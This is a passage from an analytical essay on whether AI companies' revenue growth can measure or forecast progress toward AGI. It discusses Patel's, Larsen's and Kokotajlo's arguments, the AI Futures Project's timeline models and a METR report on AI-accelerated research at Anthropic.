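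An AI could also pass because the engineers had got worse. If they had relied on AI for years and could now produce only 50 units without it, the original AI, which produces 60, would already be an Automated Coder. No company is going to run the test by dismissing all its engineers and later switching off all its AI, so in practice forecasters have to ask people who know the company which it would prefer. Those people may never have seen the company work without its engineers or without its AI.

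### The Microsoft contract and the "AGI era"

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement on 27 April 2026, and reports differ on whether the change abolished the AGI clause. The companies' own announcements are the clearest evidence. OpenAI (2025) described the previous terms in October 2025, and OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft described the new terms in nearly identical words.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
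|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Runs until an expert panel verifies AGI | Runs through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other clouds | Microsoft's Azure has exclusive access for developers until AGI | OpenAI may sell through any cloud |
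| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | No mention |
| Deciding whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | No mention |

So the revenue share and the exclusive rights no longer depend on AGI. Neither company mentioned AGI, the panel or the rights to research methods in April, and the announcements alone don't show what happened to those terms. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause is no longer in effect, while a news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, calls it an "apparent reference" to the clause. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a press briefing in September 2026 that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

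The $100 billion figure is harder to trace. It comes from the documents that The Information reported on and doesn't appear in the announcements that Willison collected. As late as February 2026, the two companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

Brockman ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

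Brockman did not appeal to any of the tests above. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, presented the claim alongside the charter's definition, but Tech Trenches found no evidence in the launch materials that Astra meets it. OpenAI also left out Astra's results on GDPval, its test of paid tasks from 44 occupations. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, the omission doesn't show that Astra would have scored badly, and a high score wouldn't have proved the claim.

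Other people's verdicts varied with their definitions. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that testers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the journalist George Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the first large language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

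Ben Goertzel, whose definition of intelligence refers to complex goals, told Musser that Astra does nothing for him that he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Speed counts under the charter's definition, since employers pay for it and an AI can outperform people by working faster. But the charter also requires high autonomy, and Goertzel was describing a tool that he directs.

### Patel's argument from revenue

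In December 2025, nine months before Astra, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the income of AI companies showed how far their models were from AGI. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, defines AGI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI as capable as human knowledge workers would spread through firms very quickly.
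2. Firms would then spend trillions of dollars a year on it, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages.
3. AI companies earn far less than that.
4. Therefore current models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

Patel was answering people who say that AI earns little because any technology takes time to spread, an explanation he calls "cope". A new employee needs weeks to learn how a firm works, but an AI could read all the firm's messages and files in minutes and acquire what its other AI workers had already learned. Hiring people is also risky, because an employer can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones and mistakes are expensive. With AI, a firm could test one copy and then start as many identical ones as it liked. Firms hire people all the time despite these problems, so Patel reasons that they would take on such an AI even more readily.

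Patel also quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares AGI to skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants. These immigrants join an economy at once, without anyone redesigning it for them. They learn the language of the office, find out what customers want, and sometimes start companies of their own. Byrnes argues that an AGI would be able to do these things too. By contrast, people have to work out how to use a steam engine or a spreadsheet before it becomes useful.

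Patel thinks current models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image problem and a model could easily learn it from training data. Patel thinks the reply misses why people are worth employing. The lab prepares slides in its own way, and next week there will be a different small task. A human assistant can learn each task from a few corrections, whereas building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved.

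### The size of the gap

Patel put the revenue of AI companies four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) below what it would be with AGI. That overstates the gap. Nobody knows exactly what the world's knowledge workers earn, but $30 trillion a year fits his "10s of trillions". At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $30 billion. Wages were about 1,000 times that, a gap of three orders of magnitude. A gap of four would require knowledge workers to earn $300 trillion a year, more than twice the output of the world economy.

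The gap has narrowed since. In August 2026, The Business Times reported a run rate of over $40 billion for OpenAI, and Reuters, citing one source, reported over $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July, a combined total of at least $105 billion. On 29 September, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI's figure had risen to nearly $70 billion. If Anthropic's revenue had not changed since July, the total was then about $135 billion.

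The table shows how many times larger wages are than revenue, for three guesses at the wages.

| Combined run rate | Wages of $10 trillion | Wages of $30 trillion | Wages of $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (start of 2026) | 333 | 1,000 | 1,667 |
| $105 billion (August 2026) | 95 | 286 | 476 |
| $135 billion (late September 2026) | 74 | 222 | 370 |

With wages of $30 trillion, the latest gap is about 2.3 orders of magnitude. The $70 billion figure is uncertain because it comes from unnamed sources and implies a very large rise in about six weeks. The total also leaves out Google and every other company that sells AI. The gap would remain large despite these problems, since even doubling the total would leave a factor of about 111.

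So Patel's number was wrong, but his third premise holds because AI companies earn far less than trillions of dollars. His forecast has held up less well. He expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 while still falling short of AGI, but two companies alone passed a rate of $100 billion in the summer of 2026.

### How fast a capable AI would spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even as it improves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and adoption, which is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged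 the building and the work around the flow of materials, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Patel and Byrnes, though, are talking about an AI that could study a firm, propose a new way of organising the work and train the staff, none of which an electric motor could do. Motors are therefore weak evidence of how quickly such a system would spread, and the AI of 2024, which couldn't do these things either, is not much better evidence. To that extent, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast and Patel's conditional claim could both be right, because they are about different kinds of technology.

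But some of the obstacles they describe don't depend on the AI's ability. A hospital can't let an AI prescribe drugs if the law requires a doctor. A bank may need somebody it can hold responsible for a loan. Byrnes's immigrants face the same barriers. A surgeon who moves to another country may wait years for a licence even though she is as skilled as before, and an engineer without a work permit earns nothing as an engineer. Immigrants, though, arrive a few at a time, into firms that already have desks, managers and procedures for new employees. An AI that could do 95% of knowledge work would arrive in all firms at once, and many of them would have to decide what to do with most of their staff.

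Byrnes's word "entrepreneurial" provides a good reply. If established firms were slow, an AGI could help new firms undercut them, and the slow ones would have to follow or close. This reply works better for advertising or software than for hospitals. But Patel's argument doesn't have to hold in every field. Even if law and custom completely protected four-fifths of knowledge-work wages, the remaining fifth would be $6 trillion, 44 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

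Software development seems to support Patel, who names coding as the exception, a field in which AI already provided a lot of value in late 2025. Programmers took it up without waiting decades, which suggests that adoption can be quick when the models are good enough. But coding is also an unusually easy field for AI to enter, because the work consists of text files, automatic tests catch many mistakes, the users can build their own tools, and few laws restrict it. Even there, a chat window was of limited help until engineers built software that let models edit files and run programs by themselves. Before then, someone judging by revenue might have concluded that the models couldn't code. Other fields may still lack such tools. If so, revenue in those fields would understate capability, which means what a system can do with suitable tools.

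Even very fast adoption takes time. Revenue would have to grow 22-fold to rise from $135 billion to $3 trillion a year, which would take more than 13 months if it doubled every three months. So revenue in October 2026 can't refute Brockman's claim about a model that OpenAI released in September. It is better evidence about older models, which firms have had longer to put to use.

AI companies offer a more direct way to separate slow adoption from missing ability, because they have no reason to adopt slowly. They know their own models better than anyone, get them first and pay only what it costs to run them. They still employ thousands of people, many of whom do ordinary office work in sales, recruitment or finance. Patel notes that these companies also pay for specially built practice environments in which a model learns to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and he asks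 why they would do this if AI models were about to learn such skills on the job. Efficiency may be part of the reason, since a skill taught once in training is available to every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

### What work is worth and what sellers can charge

Patel's second premise is weaker than his first. He writes that people would be willing to spend trillions on AI that matched human workers, and compares this with what AI companies earn. But revenue depends on the price, which can be far below the most that buyers would pay.

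Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a market report, which costs her employer $50 in wages, and an AI can now write an equally good one. A company that was the only seller of such an AI might charge $40 a report, but if five companies sell it and running it costs them 80 cents a report, competition may bring the price down to $1. The employer still gets work that used to cost $50 in wages, but the AI company's revenue rises by only $1. The other $49 stays with the employer or, if the employer also has competitors, goes to its customers through lower prices.

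At that price, AI could do all $30 trillion of knowledge work and bring in only $600 billion a year, about four and a half times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in late September. Low prices would then account for most of the 222-fold gap between the two companies' revenue and the $30 trillion.

A price far below wages is plausible, though the evidence doesn't establish a figure of 2%. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the total value of their innovations as extra profit in the second half of the twentieth century. This estimate doesn't give a price, because revenue also has to cover costs, but it does show that the companies behind a valuable technology may collect very little of its value. Patel also expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, with the leaders changing places every month or so and rivals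 soon copying each breakthrough. Under those conditions, companies can't charge anything close to an analyst's wage for long.

Sellers won't indefinitely charge less than it costs to run the AI, and that cost may rise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a later post in which Patel predicts that computing power could become ten or more times as expensive because AI systems will be able to do such valuable work with it. People who want to use the same chips to make silly videos would be priced out. If chips are scarce enough, the price of a report could rise back towards $50 despite the competition, although much of the money might then go to chipmakers.

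Low prices also increase use. At $50 the employer orders a market report once a quarter, and at $1 she may order one every day. If she bought 50 times as many, her total spending would be the same as before. This seems plausible for some kinds of work, but not for work like tax preparation, because few firms would want 50 times as many tax returns.

### What low revenue still shows

We can write the argument as a product. Let W be the total wages of knowledge workers, s the share of their work that AI is able to do, d the share of that work that firms actually give to AI, and p the price of AI as a fraction of the wage. Then revenue is

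R = W × s × d × p.

This leaves out extra use at lower prices and revenue from things nobody was paid to do, such as chatting with a bored teenager. With R at $135 billion and W at $30 trillion, s × d × p is 0.0045. Patel argues that s must be small, but the same revenue is consistent with an s of 0.95, roughly his definition of AGI, if d × p is about 0.0047. If AI work were priced at half the human wage, firms would have given AI just under 1% of the work it could do. That share would be about 5% at a tenth of the wage and about 24% at a fiftieth.

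The last case is hard to believe because people would surely notice if AI had taken over nearly a quarter of the world's office work. The first is also hard to believe, unless the AI is very new, because a firm that could halve its wage bill would want to do so quickly. The middle case is the difficult one for Patel, because an AI that could do nearly everything at a tenth of the price of a person might well have reached only 5% of its market in its first months.

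Revenue does rule out some combinations of capability, adoption and price. An AI able to do 95% of knowledge work, in full use everywhere and sold at a tenth of the wage, would bring in nearly $3 trillion a year, and no AI brings in anything close to that. AI companies also still hire people for office work, even though they could use their own models at cost, which makes it hard to explain the gap by adoption and prices alone. Patel's conclusion was therefore probably right about the models of December 2025, but it depends on the hiring evidence as well as the revenue figures.

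Revenue figures give little idea of how much ability an AI still lacks. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks that depend on one another, and an AI can do 19. The employer still needs a person for the last task and pays for the AI only as an aid to that person. If an AI can do all 20, the employer may no longer need to pay the salary at all, so one extra task could raise the AI's revenue by a factor of ten or more. Patel himself expects something similar. He thinks the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so AI may earn little while it matches the average worker and have a sudden, very large effect once it matches the best. On this view, an industry that earns 0.45% of knowledge workers' wages could be much more than 0.45% of the way to AGI.

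Patel also uses revenue to correct his definition of AGI. He says that in 2020 he would have expected a model as good as Google's Gemini 3, from late 2025, to automate half of knowledge work. Since AI companies weren't earning trillions, he concluded that his old definition had left something out, and he expects to revise it again around 2030. This is reasonable as long as he can name the missing ability and test for it separately, as he can with learning on the job. If he couldn't, and still refused to call anything AGI until it earned trillions, low revenue would rule out AGI by definition and would no longer be evidence that it was missing. In the same way, if intelligence is defined as whatever a test measures, the claim that the test measures intelligence is true by definition.

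## Forecasting capability from revenue growth

Patel reasoned from AI companies' revenue at one point in time. Other forecasters use how fast that revenue is growing to estimate when it will reach a level that only a very capable AI could generate. Their estimates depend on how long the growth lasts and which level they choose, and both are hard to determine.

### Revenue since 2024

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives a revenue series for OpenAI and Anthropic that runs to August 2026. It appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The table below adds later reports. The figures are run rates in billions of dollars, except Anthropic's last, which is its recorded revenue for July to September multiplied by four. For the start of 2025 and the start of 2026, OpenAI's figure is the combined figure minus Anthropic's.

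| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 | |
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 | |
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 | |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 | Anthropic's figure (one source, through Reuters) |
| Latest reports | nearly 70 | 68 | 138 | OpenAI's figure (through Axios) |

Combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then grew 3.5-fold in a little over seven months, equivalent to 7.5-fold in a year. You and Bye note that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it within a year. The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, which makes Anthropic look somewhat larger by comparison, but this affects estimates of growth less than estimates of size.

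Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its filings provide a check on press reports of its revenue. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives $33.24 billion for the nine months to September, from an amended filing. That leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $68 billion, so the single source who gave Reuters a run rate of $65 billion for the end of July was probably about right. Anthropic hasn't confirmed a run rate, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the space for it in the October filing is blank. There is no similar check on OpenAI's $70 billion figure.

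The filings also show revenue growth slowing, which Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls the biggest open question about the company's finances. Revenue grew nearly 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, then rose by a little under half in the third. Four quarters of growth at the third-quarter rate would multiply revenue by about 4.6.

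### Larsen's argument

Early in 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, argued from Anthropic's revenue that AGI should be expected soon. By AGI he meant AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen expected the leading AI company to earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. If the tenfold growth continued, Anthropic would reach the bottom of that range at the end of 2026 and the top at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

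Larsen prefers this method to other ways of forecasting when AGI will arrive because revenue reflects what AI does in the world, whereas nobody can say with much confidence which benchmark score or amount of computing power corresponds to AGI. He takes the range seriously, but thinks the growth rate is the weak point because he expects the trend to slow at some point and doesn't know when.

Larsen set the lower end of the range at $100 billion partly because he thought AGI in 2026 was unlikely. The early end of his forecast therefore comes from his existing beliefs about dates and depends little on the revenue data. One reader objected that Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and is nowhere near AGI. Another replied that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened anyway, while AI companies sell something new. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't make $100 billion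 a natural threshold.

For the upper end, Larsen reasoned that if one company earned about a tenth of world output, the whole AI industry would probably account for 50% to 100% of it, and AI that important would surely be AGI. Current market shares suggest a smaller industry. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, and Anthropic's $65 billion is about a third of that. With the same share, a company earning $10 trillion would belong to an industry earning $30 trillion, or roughly a quarter of world output, which leaves more room for work that the AI can't do.

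The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. The range spans a factor of 100, so crossing it takes ln 100 / ln g years if revenue grows g-fold a year. The last column starts from Anthropic's $68 billion, dated to the middle of the third quarter.

| Growth per year | Years from $100 billion to $10 trillion | Anthropic reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.0 | October 2028 |
| 7x | 2.4 | March 2029 |
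| 5x | 2.9 | September 2029 |
| 3x | 4.2 | Early 2031 |

In all four cases Anthropic passes $100 billion before the end of 2026. The first year of Larsen's forecast is therefore on course, even though growth slowed in the summer. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would end the year at about $120 billion, twelve times Larsen's starting figure.

But his premises are about different companies. The range applies to whichever company leads, while the tenfold growth comes from a company that began far behind. Part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, which You and Bye give as a reason for caution about its growth rates. OpenAI, the larger company throughout 2025, grew its revenue a little less than fourfold that year.

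Another reader applied the argument to OpenAI. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 and $10 trillion by the end of 2028, against projections of $250 billion and $800 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI could then make far more money by renting its chips to Anthropic than by using them. So either the projections for OpenAI are much too low, both companies' computing power would end up running Anthropic's models, or Anthropic's growth will slow. The last seems the most likely.

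### The puppy

One reader called the argument circular and compared it to concluding that a puppy is a mutant because it has doubled in size within weeks. If it kept growing at that rate, the puppy would outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog in the children's books, and only a mutant could grow that big.

If only AGI can earn $10 trillion a year, someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will expect the revenue trend to break well before 2028, and extending the trend line gives them no new reason to reconsider. Likewise, only a mutant puppy could outgrow Clifford the Big Red Dog, so anyone who doubts that a puppy is a mutant must doubt just as much that it will keep growing to that size.

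One reply to the puppy comparison is that we know puppies stop growing, because millions of earlier ones did, whereas there is an obvious case that AI could eventually do everything people do in the economy. This is a good reason to take very high revenue seriously as a possibility, but it doesn't depend on revenue data. Another reply is to drop the word "AGI" and say only that, at current growth, Anthropic's AI will take over large parts of the economy within a few years. The reader who made the comparison said this was the change he wanted.

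The growth that has already happened is still evidence, because it was more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 20% chance. She thinks tenfold growth in 2026 has a 60% chance if AGI is that close and a 30% chance if it isn't. After seeing the growth, she should raise her estimate to 33%. How far it moves depends on the 60% and the 30%, and she has to get those from somewhere other than the trend line. (Even with puppies, a few weeks of weighing can help to tell a Great Dane from a terrier.)

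The objection also applies mainly to the upper part of the range. Anthropic has come close to $100 billion with models that hardly anyone thinks meet Larsen's definition, so a forecaster could have extrapolated that far without assuming AGI.

### What very high revenue would imply

Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, defended the link between revenue and AGI in both directions. He thinks a company with AGI would quickly earn $1 trillion a year and then $10 trillion, which is close to Patel's premise. He considers the reverse inference, from revenue to AGI, trickier. To earn $10 trillion a year, a company would have to sell its AI to nearly every industry, and the AI would have to be valuable enough in each that customers together would pay close to a tenth of world output for it. He argues that if the AI still lacked some major human skill, the company couldn't sell it for the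 industries and jobs that need that skill, and revenue would stay below $10 trillion.

A reader replied that the world may already spend about $10 trillion on engineering, medical and legal expertise. An AI that was superb at these and poor at comedy, plumbing and AI research might earn that much if it had no competitors. Kokotajlo agreed that AI not very different from today's might reach $10 trillion after another decade of spreading through the economy, so he limited his claim to the next few years. He reasoned that a company that reached $10 trillion by 2029 would not have had time to build products around a slightly better model and reorganise every industry to use them, so its AI would have to be able to do people's jobs without those changes.

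This argument is better than Larsen's because it uses the speed of the growth to rule out slow adoption as the explanation. It also supports much weaker conclusions about the revenue levels that forecasters are likely to see soon. You and Bye estimate that if combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and models then stop improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. So reaching $1 trillion a year at some point in the 2030s would be weak evidence that anyone had built AGI.

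### Computing power

AI companies need chips to serve customers, and they can't get ten times as many every year. Kokotajlo raised this limit as an objection to Larsen. A company's revenue equals its total computing power, times the share that serves customers, times the revenue per unit of computing power serving customers. Anthropic had grown partly by moving computing power from research to customers, but it expected its total computing power to only about triple in 2027 and to grow at a similar rate in 2028. At that rate, tenfold annual revenue growth would require revenue per unit of computing power to more than triple every year.

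Over two years, computing power would grow ninefold and revenue a hundredfold, so revenue per unit of computing power would rise about elevenfold. If the share of computing power that serves customers doubled from 40% to 80%, revenue per unit of computing power serving customers would still have to rise more than fivefold, and the company couldn't double the share again.

Anthropic seems to have managed something like this in 2026. Mint reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months, from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion a year later. Revenue rose about 13-fold over the same period, so revenue per dollar of this spending roughly tripled. Spending is only a rough measure of computing power because chip prices change. Kokotajlo admitted that the growth early in the year had surprised him, but he stood by the reasoning.

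This seems unlikely to continue for long. Computing cost Anthropic about 57% of its revenue in those nine months. If spending on computing triples each year while revenue grows tenfold, that share falls to 17% after one year and 5% after two. A rival with a comparable model could then charge half as much and still make an excellent profit, so Anthropic could keep such margins only if it had a large lead or every company was short of chips.

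A rise in revenue per chip doesn't have to come from better models, either. A company may charge more because chips are scarce, or its engineers may find a way to serve twice as many customers with the same hardware. A chip shortage can also hold revenue down while capability rises, because the company can't serve everyone who wants to buy. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing, according to Mint. These should ease the shortage over the coming years. They also show how much growth Anthropic's managers expect, but their expectations aren't independent evidence of future demand.

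### Better models or more users

You and Bye ask whether revenue growth comes from progress in the models or from diffusion, the spread of existing models to more people and tasks. They expect diffusion to slow after a few years, while growth from progress can last as long as the progress does. Both have clearly mattered so far. They say revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

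Their example of a single jump is ChatGPT. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. By the end of 2023 it was earning at a rate of over $1 billion a year, and growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have produced a similar jump after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. On this view, revenue follows a series of S-shaped curves, each starting when models become good enough for some new kind of work and levelling off when most of the likely buyers have adopted them. A forecaster who extrapolates from the steep part of one curve assumes that the next will begin before that one levels off.

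A sudden shock to demand can produce similar growth for a while. The vaccine maker Moderna's revenue grew about 2.5-fold in one quarter of 2021, from a run rate of about $7 billion, and fell once the pandemic eased. No comparable shock has pushed people towards AI, so such a collapse is less likely, but record growth still doesn't guarantee further growth.

Customer data could help to separate progress from diffusion. Kahawatungu reports two relevant figures from Anthropic's filing:

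- The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026.
- Net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure usually compares what last year's customers pay now with what the same customers paid then, so they were spending about nine times as much.

If the second figure is representative, most of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. But a bank that spends nine times as much may have given the same tool to nine times as many programmers, which is diffusion, or handed over longer and harder projects because the newer models can manage them. To tell which, we would need to know what the bank's programmers do with the tool. A more direct test would be to track revenue from one model while the company sells it unchanged, although customers usually switch to the next model before the test has run long.

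The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's coding product and its other services may be nearing saturation. If the latest report on OpenAI's revenue is right, Anthropic may also have lost some growth to OpenAI, and demand for AI as a whole may not have slowed.

### Fitting revenue to capability

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's model for predicting when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) added revenue as one of three ways to set the capability level at which AI becomes an Automated Coder. The project tries to avoid extrapolating revenue from dates alone.

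They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. This gives

R(E) = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15),

where R₀ is the leading company's revenue when the best model scores E₀, and R(E) is its revenue when the best model scores E. Every five points multiply revenue by about 2.15. The forecasters extend the curve, guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, and read off the score. The rest of their model then estimates when AI will reach that score.

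Linking revenue to capability in this way, rather than to time, lets the model account for changes in the pace of AI progress. In the model, the index and revenue both rise more slowly if data centre construction slows down, and faster if AI speeds up AI research.

The formula attributes all revenue growth to capability. The index and the number of people using AI have both risen steadily since 2023, so fitting a curve to those years can't separate their effects. Taken literally, the formula implies that revenue would stop growing as soon as models stopped improving, but You and Bye have good reason to expect that it would continue to grow. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the method leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of computing power that serves customers. It adds that revenue might not be an exponential function of the index even if both stayed constant.

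The forecasters allow for this by judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used the current rate of five- to sevenfold a year as their median. In their model the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue would grow tenfold for every 18 to 21 points. The slower rate looks sensible after the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth was slightly below their range. However, the forecast therefore depends more on a judgement about growth than on the fitted curve.

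The guess at the Automated Coder's revenue matters even more. The next table shows how many months the leading company would need to reach three possible revenue levels, starting from $65 billion and growing at a constant rate. The levels are illustrative, not the forecasters' estimates.

| Revenue at the Automated Coder | 10x a year | 7x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 8 | 9 | 11 |
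| $1 trillion | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| $3 trillion | 20 | 24 | 29 |

Raising the revenue figure from $300 billion to $3 trillion adds 12 to 17 months to the forecast. Either revenue figure would be hard to call unreasonable, because the milestone concerns what one company would prefer to lose, and its customers' spending is only indirectly related to that.

### Three methods and one model

The other two methods use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and time horizons, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. The AI Futures Project gives coding uplift the most weight, mainly because it is clearer what value corresponds to an Automated Coder. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo starts from a present uplift of 2, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1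 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. Using the full model's threshold of 32 would add only three or four months, whereas the choice between $300 billion and $3 trillion in revenue changes the forecast by a year or more.

The forecasters also expect uplift minus 1 to follow a steadier exponential than time horizons do. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

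Uplift and revenue have not moved together very closely in the past. According to a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the AI Futures Project's own scoring of *AI 2027* once put the leading AI companies' revenue at 80% of what the scenario had predicted, and uplift at only 17%. A commenter added that revenue has since overtaken the prediction. The AI Futures Project attributes part of the low uplift score to its later conclusion that uplift started lower than the scenario assumed. Even so, anyone who judged coding uplift by revenue would have been far too optimistic.

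In August all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo said he was struck that they agreed "independently", and he became slightly more confident as a result. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would produce. That is a sensible precaution, and the group also admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. (Lifland had looked at the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.)

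The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be. The methods use different data (customers' payments, engineers' reports and test results), but the same people chose the parameters, and someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 will find it natural to guess a revenue that fits that date. The methods also differ on how much progress remains but share the same model of how fast AI improves, so if that speed is wrong, all three forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

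The forecasters' dates also differed far more than the dates from Kokotajlo's methods did. After each had made his own adjustments, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. All of these dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development.

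### The update of November 2026

The problem was the model's assumption about speed. On 10 November, less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier. They now focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They all expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

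Their main evidence is a report by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation that spent 11 weeks studying AI development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. All three methods shared this error, so their agreement did not guard against it.

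Revenue isn't among the methods listed in the November summary. The new forecasts instead extrapolate measures such as AI's research judgement, employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. The simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The earliest result, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the existing model that match METR's estimate for November.

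Revenue would have been a poor guide to this change. Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, so no customer could pay for them. An AI used for research inside the company brings in no money until the company sells something it helped to build. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, just as its employees were reporting larger gains from AI than ever.

Outsiders can, however, check revenue much more easily than a developer's internal evidence about AI progress. A company is legally responsible for the figures in a share offering. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There’s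 No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that timelines should get shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worries that some people are now overreacting to a single report.

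## What moves demand besides capability

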